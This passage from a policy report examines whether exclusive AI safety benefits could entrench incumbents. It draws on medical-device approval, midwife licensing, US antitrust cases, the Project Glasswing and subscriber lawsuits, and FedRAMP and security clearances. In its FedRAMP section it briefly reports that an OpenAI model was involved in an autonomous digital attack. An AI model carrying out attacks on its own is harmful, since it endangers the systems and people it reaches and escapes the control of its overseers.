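This finding both weakens and supports the objection to exclusive benefits. An incumbent that goes first may make approval quicker for its competitors, but a small firm with a new kind of product may not be able to afford the longer wait for approval. Firms short of money were between 25 and 52 per cent less common among pioneers than among followers. An approval system can therefore penalise pioneers and still favour large firms, because large firms can better afford to go first.

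Stern (2013) noted when presenting early results that the comparison covers only devices that eventually won approval. It therefore leaves out firms that ran out of money while waiting. Stern also agreed that being first on the market has commercial advantages that may make up for the delay, so a longer wait does not prove that pioneers do worse overall.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) compared types of medical device for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relaxed its requirements with types for which it had not. Both the number and the quality of new technologies rose where the FDA relaxed its requirements, especially among small and inexperienced firms. This is better evidence than Stern's that approval costs hold back entrants in particular, because it shows what happened when those costs fell.

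The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a brief on the same study, adds that deregulation can make products safer and cheaper. It estimates that relaxing the rules for another 2,500 types of moderate-risk device could bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year. That estimate depends on deregulation having the same effect on these devices as on those already deregulated. It may not, because the FDA had reason to deregulate first the devices it thought least needed strict rules.

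Evidence on the EU's newer rules for medical devices is less direct. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that until recently, claims that delays reduce innovation relied on companies' own reports. It describes a new economic model in which a longer assessment reduces the time a company can sell under patent protection. In the model, three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development for the EU market by about 13 per cent. This estimate comes from a calibrated model, not from observing how firms have responded. The proposed extension would compensate firms for the time the safety assessment takes while keeping the assessment in place.

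### When licensing saved lives

The best evidence that licensing can improve safety comes from the licensing of American midwives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) covers 1900 to 1940, when 22 states and at least a dozen municipalities began requiring midwives to hold a licence. Because the laws took effect at different times, it compares changes in maternal deaths in places that adopted a law with changes elsewhere.

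Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or roughly 50 deaths for every 100,000 births at the death rates of the early twentieth century. The effect was larger in states that required midwives to graduate from a recognised school, and in cities, where enforcement seems to have been stricter. Licensing may also have reduced infant deaths slightly, but the evidence is weaker because there were many other campaigns to reduce them at the time.

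Other improvements in hygiene could have produced the same result, so Anderson and colleagues also looked at deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth. These deaths should have fallen too if people had become more careful about cleanliness, but the researchers found no sign that this explained the result. The check makes that explanation less likely but does not rule out other reforms that improved care during childbirth.

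The laws do not seem to have reduced the number of professional midwives. The estimated effect is an increase of about 12 midwives per 100,000 women of childbearing age, from an average of 74, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Census records missed many of the untrained relatives and neighbours who attended one or two births a year, so nobody knows how many of them stopped.

Doctors who supported the midwifery laws stood to gain from them because they competed with midwives for patients, and some wanted to abolish midwifery altogether. Doctors and public health officials blamed midwives for deadly infections, even though studies at the time found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. The laws still saved lives, so this is a bootleggers-and-Baptists case in which a rule with self-interested backers achieved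 its public purpose.

Anderson and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which tightening or loosening existing licences made little difference to patients' health. The midwifery laws brought basic training and oversight to an occupation that previously had neither. Further requirements may add much less safety while still raising the cost of entry.

A licence can make entry easier if it replaces a stricter rule. Kiser (2024) studied US births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states widened mothers' choice by licensing midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that this affected the health of mothers or infants. Low-risk pregnancies accounted for much of the increase, so the result may not apply to riskier births. An approval scheme for restricted AI models could similarly widen access if developers would otherwise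 share the models with nobody.

### What carries over to AI

Figures such as the 29 per cent fall in employment or the 47 per cent fall in new apps should not be used to forecast entry into frontier AI. Most of the rules studied were compulsory and applied to thousands of firms or workers, whereas AI safety benefits are mostly optional and concern a handful of developers. The same compliance cost could matter much more to an app developer or a dental assistant, who needs far less starting capital than a frontier AI developer.

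An exclusive benefit that is valuable enough could widen the gap between members and outsiders more than a compulsory test would, because a compulsory duty also burdens incumbents, while the benefit only helps them. The effect of compulsory rules is therefore not an upper limit on the effect of optional benefits.

The effect on frontier developers would also be hard to measure directly because there are so few of them. Suppose a new one appears every two years on average, and a coalition's rules halve that rate. The expected number of entrants over four years would fall from two to one. But if entrants arrive at random, there would be a 41 per cent chance of one or none even if the rules had no effect. If the rules stopped entry completely, it would still take six years for the probability of seeing no entrants by chance alone to fall to 5 per cent.

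Buyers are much easier to study, because many thousands of businesses use AI models. Researchers could copy the method of Johnson and colleagues by recording which developers these businesses use before and after a safety certificate becomes available. Their GDPR study is also the closest parallel to an optional benefit, because small vendors lost customers even though no law excluded them, apparently in part because websites thought large vendors were safer. A certificate that only large developers held could have the same effect on business customers. If small developers could also obtain one, it might reduce that effect by giving buyers a reason to trust unfamiliar firms.

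Stern's result suggests that the order in which developers go through government testing could also matter. The first company to submit a new kind of model may spend months helping testers decide what to measure. Later applicants benefit from that work if the testers publish the resulting test. But if only coalition members can see it, each outsider may face the same uncertainty as the first company, and smaller outsiders will find the delay harder to withstand.

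The midwifery study offers some support for introducing basic safety tests where none exist, but the comparison has limits. Midwives could learn simple practices already known to reduce the danger, such as cleanliness and knowing when to call a doctor, while developers have no equally well-proven way to make a frontier model safe. Maternal deaths were also common enough for researchers to detect a fall of 7 or 8 per cent. If an AI safety rule prevented a disaster that would otherwise happen once in fifty years, a similar study would probably find no benefit for decades, while any burden on entrants could show up much sooner.

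## Court rulings on safety standards and closed memberships

Lawsuits sometimes reveal what people intended a rule to do, because companies have to hand over letters and meeting notes as evidence. Statistical studies seldom reveal this, though they can show that fewer firms entered a market after a rule took effect. Several US rulings since 1945 describe how established firms used a safety standard or a closed membership against a competitor, while others allowed similar exclusions.

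### How US courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of whether they did any harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

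Under the rule of reason, the challenger must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. That last step closely resembles the fifth premise of the objection to exclusive benefits, which is that a less exclusive design would reward restraint equally well.

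The choice of test often decides the case, because plaintiffs lose most rule-of-reason cases and defendants have almost no defence under the per se rule. The government can sue, and so can competitors and customers, who normally collect three times their losses if they win.

### Safety standards used against rivals

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer of gas burners sued the American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and competing manufacturers. The association tested burners and gave a seal to those it approved. Radiant said its burner had twice failed to get the seal although it was safer and more efficient than burners that had one. The utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, so nobody could use Radiant's product.

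The Supreme Court held that a joint refusal of this kind was illegal per se. However, it was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so it assumed that Radiant's account was true. The case illustrates how a seal of approval can shut a company out of a market, but it is not evidence that the association's tests were unfair.

*Hydrolevel* (1982) is better evidence because a jury had heard the facts. McDonnell & Miller was the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel sold a competing device with a short delay, so that moving water would not shut the boiler down needlessly. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell.

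A McDonnell vice-president was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code, which most states had written into law. He and the committee's chairman helped prepare a letter asking the society whether the code allowed a delay. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply suggested that a delay could be dangerous, and McDonnell's sales staff used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

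The Supreme Court held the society liable because its officials had appeared to speak for it, even though the society had gained nothing and its leaders had not approved the scheme. The Court reasoned that liability would give such bodies a motive to prevent abuse. McDonnell needed only a hostile interpretation of one paragraph of the code, not a change to the code itself. An AI coalition would have to make similar interpretations whenever a developer proposed a new kind of safeguard.

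*Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 its members voted on a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings. Makers of steel conduit spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube's recruits included sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

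The jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules but had subverted its procedures. Neither this verdict nor the one in *Hydrolevel* established that the excluded product was safe. Some people sincerely worried that plastic conduit would give off poisonous fumes in a fire, and the vote to exclude it may have been right even though the meeting was packed. Both cases strongly support the objection's third premise, that incumbents influence the criteria, but they do not show how much safety or competition the public lost.

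### Closed memberships

The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, made it hard for members' local competitors to join. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court considered the agency's rules, which barred its more than 1,200 member newspapers from supplying their news to non-members. The board could admit an applicant at no charge if no local member competed with it. If a local competitor objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of all members and had to pay a tenth of everything its local competitors had paid the agency since 1900. A New York morning newspaper would have had to pay more than $1.4 million.

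These terms created a barrier to entry unrelated to the quality of the applicant's journalism. The Court found them illegal even though other news agencies existed and newspapers could publish without this one. It upheld an order that stopped the agency from considering whether an applicant would compete with existing members, but it did not require the agency to admit everyone. An AI coalition could apply the same principle by rejecting a developer for failing its safety tests but not for threatening a member's sales.

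*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned how a closed body makes its decisions. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, was not a member of the exchange but had private telephone wires to ten member firms. The exchange ordered those firms to cut the wires, without giving Silver notice, a hearing or any reason. The Supreme Court acknowledged that federal law gave the exchange a duty to regulate its members, which could justify some exclusions that antitrust law would otherwise forbid. But that duty did not require the exchange to act in secret, so the exchange could not use it as a defence.

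*Silver* suggests that a government mandate to promote safety would not excuse every exclusion by a coalition. Written reasons and a hearing would help outsiders tell whether an objection is about safety or commercial interests. A developer that knows which test it failed can fix the model or challenge the result.

### When courts allow exclusion

*Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) limited these precedents. About 100 office-supply shops owned a wholesale business together and shared its profits. They expelled one shop, Pacific Stationery, without a hearing, but it could still buy from the wholesaler at the same prices as before. The Supreme Court refused to treat the expulsion as illegal per se without evidence that the group had market power or controlled something that competitors needed to compete effectively. The lack of a hearing did not by itself violate antitrust law.

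A federal appeals court reached a similar result in *Consolidated Metal Products* (1988). The American Petroleum Institute was slow to grant its seal to a new kind of sucker rod, a part used to pump oil from wells. The manufacturer sued and lost, mainly because oil companies remained free to buy rods without the seal. An industry body may give an unfavourable opinion of a product, or none, as long as it does not force buyers to follow it.

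Unlike these rods, Radiant's burner needed gas to work. Computing power could play the same role in frontier AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum and also rent out computing power. There is no sign that they plan to refuse it to developers without a safety certificate, but an agreement to do so would look much more like *Radiant Burners*.

A lawful safety certificate can still do economic harm. If enough buyers independently require a certificate that an entrant cannot get, the entrant may stay out of the market, yet it would probably have no legal claim against any of those buyers. A court can therefore reject a suit without finding that entry was easy.

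### Why safety is a weak defence

*Professional Engineers* (1978) is the main reason to doubt that a court would excuse a restriction because it prevents deaths. An engineers' society barred its members from competing on price for a job, arguing that low bids would lead to careless work and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument without deciding whether it was true. Under the rule of reason, judges ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good for the public.

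Felstead uses this ruling to explain why developers could lose a case about an agreed pause even if the court did not apply the per se rule. The argument that racing to build AI is too dangerous is much like the engineers' argument about bidding. But Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test, because an AI disaster could harm huge numbers of people who never dealt with any developer. No court has yet accepted this argument.

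Developers might also rely on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams must agree on some rules to have any games to sell. But developers can sell frontier models without any agreement to pause, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

*Professional Engineers* does not put every safety standard at legal risk. The society's rule suppressed price competition, whereas a requirement that bridges carry a certain weight leaves engineers free to compete on price. Similarly, a shared test for dangerous capabilities is easier to defend than an agreement that every developer will work more slowly.

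### Why litigated cases are an unrepresentative sample

Lawsuits make abuse look more common than it is, because its victims are more likely to sue. Suppose that standards bodies reject products from 1,000 firms, ten of them unfairly. If half of those ten firms sue, and 1 per cent of the others do, there will be about 15 suits. About a third of the suits would involve real abuse, although only 1 per cent of the rejections did.

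Other harms never reach a court. A founder who gives up after reading the entry conditions has no company that could sue, and defendants facing embarrassing evidence often settle before trial. Hydrolevel waited 11 years from the harmful letter to the Supreme Court's ruling. An AI start-up whose model may be outdated within months might run out of money long before it could win.

These biases work in opposite directions, so nobody can use the rulings to estimate how common abuse is. The rulings are still good evidence that abuse can happen in respected bodies with a real safety purpose, and that very few people can sometimes carry it out.

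### Is Project Glasswing a closed membership?

In *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’*, Singh applies Section 1 to Anthropic's decision to share a restricted model with selected organisations. Singh warns that exchanging technical information could align the participants' market behaviour, and that a court might treat the project as a concerted refusal to deal, an agreement among firms not to supply others. Google, for instance, could find flaws in its browser before competing browser makers had the chance. CrowdStrike, a large security company, received access that smaller security firms did not.

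The refusal claim has a serious weakness. A refusal is concerted only if several firms agree on it, and Singh offers no evidence that any participant helped Anthropic, which owns the model, decide who else could use it. Members of the Associated Press, by contrast, could vote on whether to admit their own competitors. Since *Colgate* (1919), courts have generally let a company acting alone choose its customers. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule on boycotts to agreements between direct competitors.

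Evidence that a participant had asked Anthropic to keep a competitor out would change the legal analysis. In *Klor's* (1959), the Supreme Court let a small appliance shop sue a neighbouring department store for allegedly getting manufacturers to cut off the shop's supplies. Google's position also needs care because Google took part in the project and competes with Anthropic, so an agreement between the two to deny access to a third developer would be an agreement between direct competitors.

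Section 2 of the Sherman Act can apply to a company acting alone, but only if it has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House official who counted at least five frontier developers in March 2026. Project Glasswing's model may have had no equal when the project began a month later, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* soon mentioned OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as another model with advanced cyber capabilities. Such a short lead would make lasting monopoly power hard to prove.

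Anthropic could also argue that the project has a security purpose. It could say that giving attackers a tool for breaking into computers is dangerous, and that the project makes software safer for everyone, including customers of firms left out. It would not need to claim, as the engineers' society did, that competition is dangerous. Felstead describes a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information to counter cyber threats. This could answer part of Singh's complaint about information exchange, but the exemption does not address whom a company must admit.

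The security argument is a better reason to vet applicants than to admit a large security company and turn away a small one that would pass the same checks. If a court did apply the rule of reason to a refusal claim, excluded firms could propose equal vetting as the less restrictive alternative. Singh's suggestion that the project is per se illegal seems unlikely to succeed, but the complaint that its selection criteria are unclear is fair.

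Singh recommends asking the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The review could limit how long the exclusivity lasts and stop participants from using the model to improve their commercial products. The department quickly issued several review letters for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. A favourable letter would make government action less likely but would not stop an excluded company from suing.

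### Which kinds of cooperation are riskiest

Felstead compares forms of safety cooperation by their legal risk, partly using Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's scheme for coordinated pauses. The table lists these forms from least to most risky, in Felstead's judgement.

| Form of cooperation | Risk under Section 1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pause that the law requires | None | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy |
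| A pause that each developer chooses alone | Little | There is no agreement |
| Joint safety tests and shared accident reports | Low | They would probably pass the rule of reason, unless firms also shared prices or release dates |
| Separate contracts with one outside auditor, who can trigger pauses for all | Intermediate | The auditor is independent, but one firm's failed test stops another's work |
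| A contract between developers to pause together | High | Competitors agree to limit output |
| An agreed minimum price for safer models, or a division of customers | Highest | Courts treat both as illegal per se |

Felstead points out that an effective pause needs firm commitments, checks and penalties for cheating, and that these same features help to prove an illegal agreement. Pausing, one of the most burdensome duties for developers, therefore carries the greatest legal risk. A coalition that follows cautious legal advice may ask its members for joint tests and accident reports but not for delays. If it also gives them valuable exclusive benefits, they will be well rewarded for modest restraint.

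Felstead's legal concerns fall into four categories, which are limits on output, price fixing, division of markets and the sharing of sensitive information. Singh's main concern, the exclusion of outsiders, is not among them. A coalition needs both analyses, because customers may sue over duties that slow products down and rejected developers may sue over benefits they can't get.

US enforcers have offered little recent guidance. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that the enforcers withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) quotes Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that replacing the guidelines is "key to promoting certainty". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Assefi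 also warned AI companies against unlawful collaboration.

The old guidelines would have protected few safety coalitions in any case. Their safe zone covered joint research only if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. With five frontier developers, at most two could have worked together inside the safe zone. Enforcers worry less about a collaboration when enough competitors stay outside it, but a pause works best when every developer joins.

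Congress has reduced the risk for some joint research. Under a 1993 law that Felstead describes, courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures. Ventures that notify the government can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple the loss. The law excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, so it probably would not cover a joint pause.

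### The subscribers' suit of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other paying subscribers across the country. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an order stopping the conduct and a jury trial.

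The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements and contains no leaked documents. The subscribers treat an essay by Amodei as an offer to slow down and other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Sam Altman had replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The subscribers cite this exchange as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

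According to Stan, the complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. It doesn't have to, because under *Professional Engineers* a sincere belief that competition is dangerous would not be a defence.

The subscribers will find it harder to prove an agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies because similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself suggest a conspiracy. Executives who all say that AI should develop more slowly may simply share an opinion. The subscribers' best evidence may be a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They would still have to show that this work included a commitment to slow down, not just joint testing or discussion.

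Even a weak case can have a high expected cost for the defendants. Suppose that a slowdown made a $240 yearly subscription worth 5 per cent less to each of 50 million subscribers. Damages would be $12 a person, tripled to $36, for a total of $1.8 billion. A 10 per cent chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $180 million before legal fees. This invented example illustrates why Felstead expects uncertainty to discourage cooperation that courts might eventually allow.

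No ruling on the subscribers' claims had been reported by early December 2026. The filing is evidence of legal risk, but not of an illegal agreement. It also provides little evidence about barriers to entry, because the subscribers complain about slower improvement by existing developers, not the exclusion of new ones.

### Government benefits and lobbying

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to companies asking Congress or government agencies for AI regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Such an objection would have little chance of succeeding. In *Noerr* (1961), truck companies sued railways over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt trucking. The railways had disguised some of their material as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court still ruled that the Sherman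 Act did not apply, because people may petition the government even if they hope to ruin a competitor. The main exception is for shams, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor with the cost of fighting them.

Antitrust law also largely does not apply to government decisions. If a federal agency tests only certain companies' models or gives certified bidders an advantage, an excluded developer may be able to challenge the decision under procurement or administrative law, but it will usually have no antitrust claim against the agency or the companies that lobbied for the decision. Incumbents that want protection therefore face less antitrust risk if they seek it from a government than if they arrange it among themselves. For the same reason, the lack of antitrust rulings against government-granted benefits is not evidence that they are harmless.

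Antitrust immunity can fail when a government lets an industry regulate itself. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners* (2015), practising dentists controlled a state board that ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held that the board was not immune because the state did not actively supervise it. If a state let leading AI developers run a certification board, it would need to review the board's decisions itself, or rejected firms could bring antitrust claims against the members.

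In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court held that steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability for packing a private association's meeting, even though governments routinely turned the association's electrical code into law. But the plastic conduit maker that sued recovered damages only for sales it lost because its product lacked the association's approval, not for those it lost because governments adopted the code. If incumbents manipulated an AI coalition's safety test and a legislature later made that test compulsory, an excluded developer might likewise recover its losses from lacking the coalition's certificate but not the potentially much larger losses from lacking a licence.

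## Cloud authorization and security clearances in US government technology markets

The US government already runs two approval systems that decide which technology companies can sell to it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services, and facility clearances determine which companies may handle classified information. Both systems have long records of what happens when companies need security approval to compete for contracts, though neither tests whether an AI model is safe.

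### How a cloud service gets approved

The White House budget office started FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies would stop duplicating one another's security reviews, according to *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, now manages the programme. It covers only unclassified information.

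A company on the traditional path, known as Rev5, goes through five steps:

1. It finds a federal agency willing to sponsor it.
2. It documents how its service meets a long list of security requirements, such as encrypting data and recording who has access to it.
3. It hires an independent assessor to test the service.
4. The sponsoring agency reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.
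5. FedRAMP carries out a final review and lists the service in its public marketplace.

Other agencies can then reuse the approval, which makes each later federal customer easier to win than the first. *Reforming FedRAMP*, a guide from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes how a second agency reads the existing security file instead of starting again, though it must still make its own decision about the risk. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, agencies granted 350 of these reuse approvals, compared with 131 new Rev5 authorizations, according to FedRAMP (2025).

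Sponsorship has a free-rider problem because the sponsoring agency does most of the work on an approval that every other agency can use. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, complained in 2024 that several agencies sponsored no services and relied on the work of others. A newcomer needs an agency that wants its product enough to do that work, while a company already selling to the government can ask its existing customers.

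For years the main alternative was a joint board of several agencies, but ITIF reports that it typically reviewed only three providers a quarter. It also gave priority to services it thought the whole government might use, which put specialised products at a disadvantage. By October 2024 the board had been closed for nearly a year.

### What approval cost and how long it took

By its own account, FedRAMP authorized little more than 350 services in 13 years under its old system, or about 27 a year. Final reviews were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Newcomers who found a sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years. Nearly 90 services were waiting in October 2024, and FedRAMP planned to finish only 50 reviews in the following year.

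The requirements also pushed companies to build separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP describes as more expensive and less effective than the commercial ones. Nearly every service approved in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was one of these government versions. Like a flat certification fee, this expense most burdens companies with few federal customers.

Data on the cost of approval are poor. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA, OMB lag on FedRAMP improvements, GAO finds* (2024) reported that most costs for a single approval ranged from $69,000 to $400,000, with outliers of $12,000 and more than $700,000. GAO gives the full range of estimates as tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and attributes the spread partly to differences in how agencies and companies calculate their costs.

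Better figures on assessment costs are unlikely soon. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed that companies report what their assessments cost, but it dropped the idea a month later, explaining that commenters considered the prices private and that some warned companies might falsify them (FedRAMP, 2026). It also dropped a plan to require pricing information in its marketplace because almost all industry commenters raised concerns, although almost all agency commenters welcomed the plan. This is a small but well-documented case of industry changing a rule. Public prices would probably have helped newcomers most, since established vendors already know roughly what an assessment costs, but there is no evidence that commenters wanted to keep newcomers out.

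FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds* notes that industry critics have called the programme a barrier to entry for some cloud companies. The barrier has never been perfect, because some agencies have treated FedRAMP as optional even though they are supposed to use it. Nine agencies told GAO that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP approval.

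### What the checks are worth

*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that FedRAMP approved a Microsoft service for sensitive government data despite years of concern about its security. In late 2024, government reviewers wrote that missing documentation left them without confidence in the service. Dudley and Burke also point to a conflict of interest, because the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor. The case shows that a demanding process can keep newcomers waiting for years and still approve a large incumbent that has not given satisfactory answers, though one case cannot show whether FedRAMP would have rejected a small applicant with the same gaps.

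Approval also does little good if agencies stop monitoring the systems afterwards. GAO examined how four agencies handled security, incidents and service agreements for eight cloud systems, and found that they fully followed the recommended practices for only three. The State Department, for example, could not show that it had reviewed the regular security reports from one of its providers. GAO's sample was too small to represent the whole government.

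Nobody knows how many breaches FedRAMP has prevented. A simple comparison of approved and unapproved services could mislead in either direction. Approved services hold government data and so attract more determined attackers, but their providers may have had better security before approval. Delay is therefore much easier to measure from the records than protection, and a critic who relied on the records alone would make almost any security check look wasteful.

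FedRAMP authorization also leaves out much of what an AI safety coalition would care about. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to federal workers through ChatGPT Enterprise, which FedRAMP had already authorized. The release came weeks after one of those models was involved in an autonomous digital attack. FedRAMP's requirements mainly concern how a service protects data, so an authorized service can add a new model without anyone having assessed how that model behaves.

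### The clearance a company cannot request for itself

Companies that handle classified information need a facility clearance, which is a decision about the whole company and not just its building. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency handles most of these clearances. Federal industrial security rules do not allow a company to apply on its own behalf. It must be sponsored by a government agency or cleared contractor that has a genuine need for it to see classified material.

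The government then reviews who owns and controls the company. The company's disclosures must include any foreign holding of 5 per cent or more in a class of its shares, and its foreign debts and income. Foreign investment does not automatically disqualify the company. The government may accept a board resolution if the foreign stake is small. For a controlling stake, it may insist that US citizens with security clearances run the business with little or no involvement from the foreign owner. An AI start-up that has raised money from overseas funds may have to renegotiate its investors' rights before it can do classified work.

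Senior managers and the employee in charge of security need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. According to official figures from late 2024, a top secret clearance took roughly eight months, although the government can grant interim clearances sooner. The government charges no fee, but the company must pay for security staff, training and record-keeping while it waits.

A company that stores classified material also needs approved premises, and the most sensitive intelligence requires a specially built room that officials must inspect. Some cleared companies store no classified material, and their employees work at a government site or in a larger contractor's offices. This saves money, but the company has to fit its work around the host's rooms and computers.

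These rules are circular, because a company needs a clearance to do classified work, but nobody may sponsor it for one unless they have classified work for it to do. The company may also struggle to show that its product would be useful, because the details of the problem are classified. An agency can sponsor a company that is still competing for a contract if the company needs classified information to prepare its bid, but the company must first persuade the agency that it is a serious candidate.

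Roughly 10,000 companies hold facility clearances, so the system admits many firms, but that figure doesn't measure how many others could have done the work. A company that never found a sponsor could not apply, so it does not appear in the records as a rejected applicant.

### A small AI company without a federal customer

A hypothetical company has 30 employees, 18 months of cash and a model that checks benefit claims for errors. In 2024 it finds an official who likes the product, but the official's agency does not have the staff to sponsor a FedRAMP review. The company might be able to afford the assessor's fee, but even if another agency agreed at once to sponsor the review, the process would take two to three years. By then the company would have run out of money, or its model would be obsolete.

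The company could instead sell through a firm that already has approval. If it runs its model on an approved provider's computers, it can rely on the provider's safeguards for buildings, networks and storage, and needs to document only its own part. The provider can also add the model to a service it already sells to agencies. Edwards (2026), in *Vannevar Earns FedRAMP High Authorization for AI-Driven Tech*, describes how Vannevar got approval at the programme's highest level through a partnership with Knox Systems.

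Large developers have used this route too. Anthropic's models first reached classified government networks in 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, and Amazon's cloud. Although Anthropic was well funded, it found it easier to use these companies' existing approvals than to start by getting its own.

Borrowing a host's approval makes sense for a company with low federal sales. In a hypothetical case where getting and keeping its own approval would cost $1.5 million over three years, and a host takes 20 per cent of its federal revenue, the host is cheaper until the company's three-year federal revenue passes $7.5 million. Above that, the company would save money with its own approval, but by then its customers may have built their systems around the host.

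The host may also be a competitor, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent out approved computing and sell their own AI models. A host can promote its own model, change its fees or learn which agencies are interested in the newcomer's product. The host could also lose its approval. In July 2026 FedRAMP placed ten services in remediation, including one from Accenture's federal business, and threatened to revoke their certification because the providers had not answered its test messages. Relying on a host therefore lowers the barrier for an entrant but gives an incumbent partial control over it.

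### FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x in March 2025. It replaces much of the written description of a service's security with automated measurements, and FedRAMP itself acts as the sponsor, so a company no longer needs to find an agency to sponsor it. The first pilot drew 26 complete applications in less than three months. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says that removing the sponsor requirement made it possible for several kinds of product to apply, especially tools for managing compliance. This is the best available evidence that the requirement had been keeping firms out, although some applicants may have come mainly for the lighter paperwork.

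In summer 2026, FedRAMP opened the new path to all cloud providers and replaced the old levels with four classes of certification (*Propelling Change*, 2026). The table uses descriptions from Bennet's *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (2026) and counts from Will's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (2026).

| Class | Closest old level | Intended for | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
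|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (replaces a "ready" label) | Companies entering the federal market | 7 |
| B | Low | Light or small-scale use | 12 from the pilot, none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | Common business services, including agency-wide use | About 14 from the pilot, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | The most sensitive unclassified data | None |

Class A does the most to help companies that don't yet have a federal customer. According to FedRAMP (2026), they can apply with a standard commercial security audit, known as SOC 2 Type II. Once a company has a federal customer, it gets 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. The hypothetical start-up could therefore postpone the more expensive work until it had revenue to pay for it. FedRAMP also opened a temporary route for companies that had lost their sponsor partway through the old process.

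At least one buyer has also changed its practice. Edwards (2026), in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*, reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs told vendors in July 2026 that they did not need an existing certification to win a cloud contract. If other departments follow, a company could win its first contract and then use it to justify the cost of certification. Otherwise, newcomers could still lose to certified competitors even if certification became easy.

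GSA estimated in August 2025 that a FedRAMP authorization took about five weeks, down from more than a year on average the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025). That estimate appears to cover only FedRAMP's own review, not the months a company spends preparing or looking for a sponsor. By the end of September, FedRAMP had completed a record 144 authorizations for the year, but 131 of them came through the old Rev5 path.

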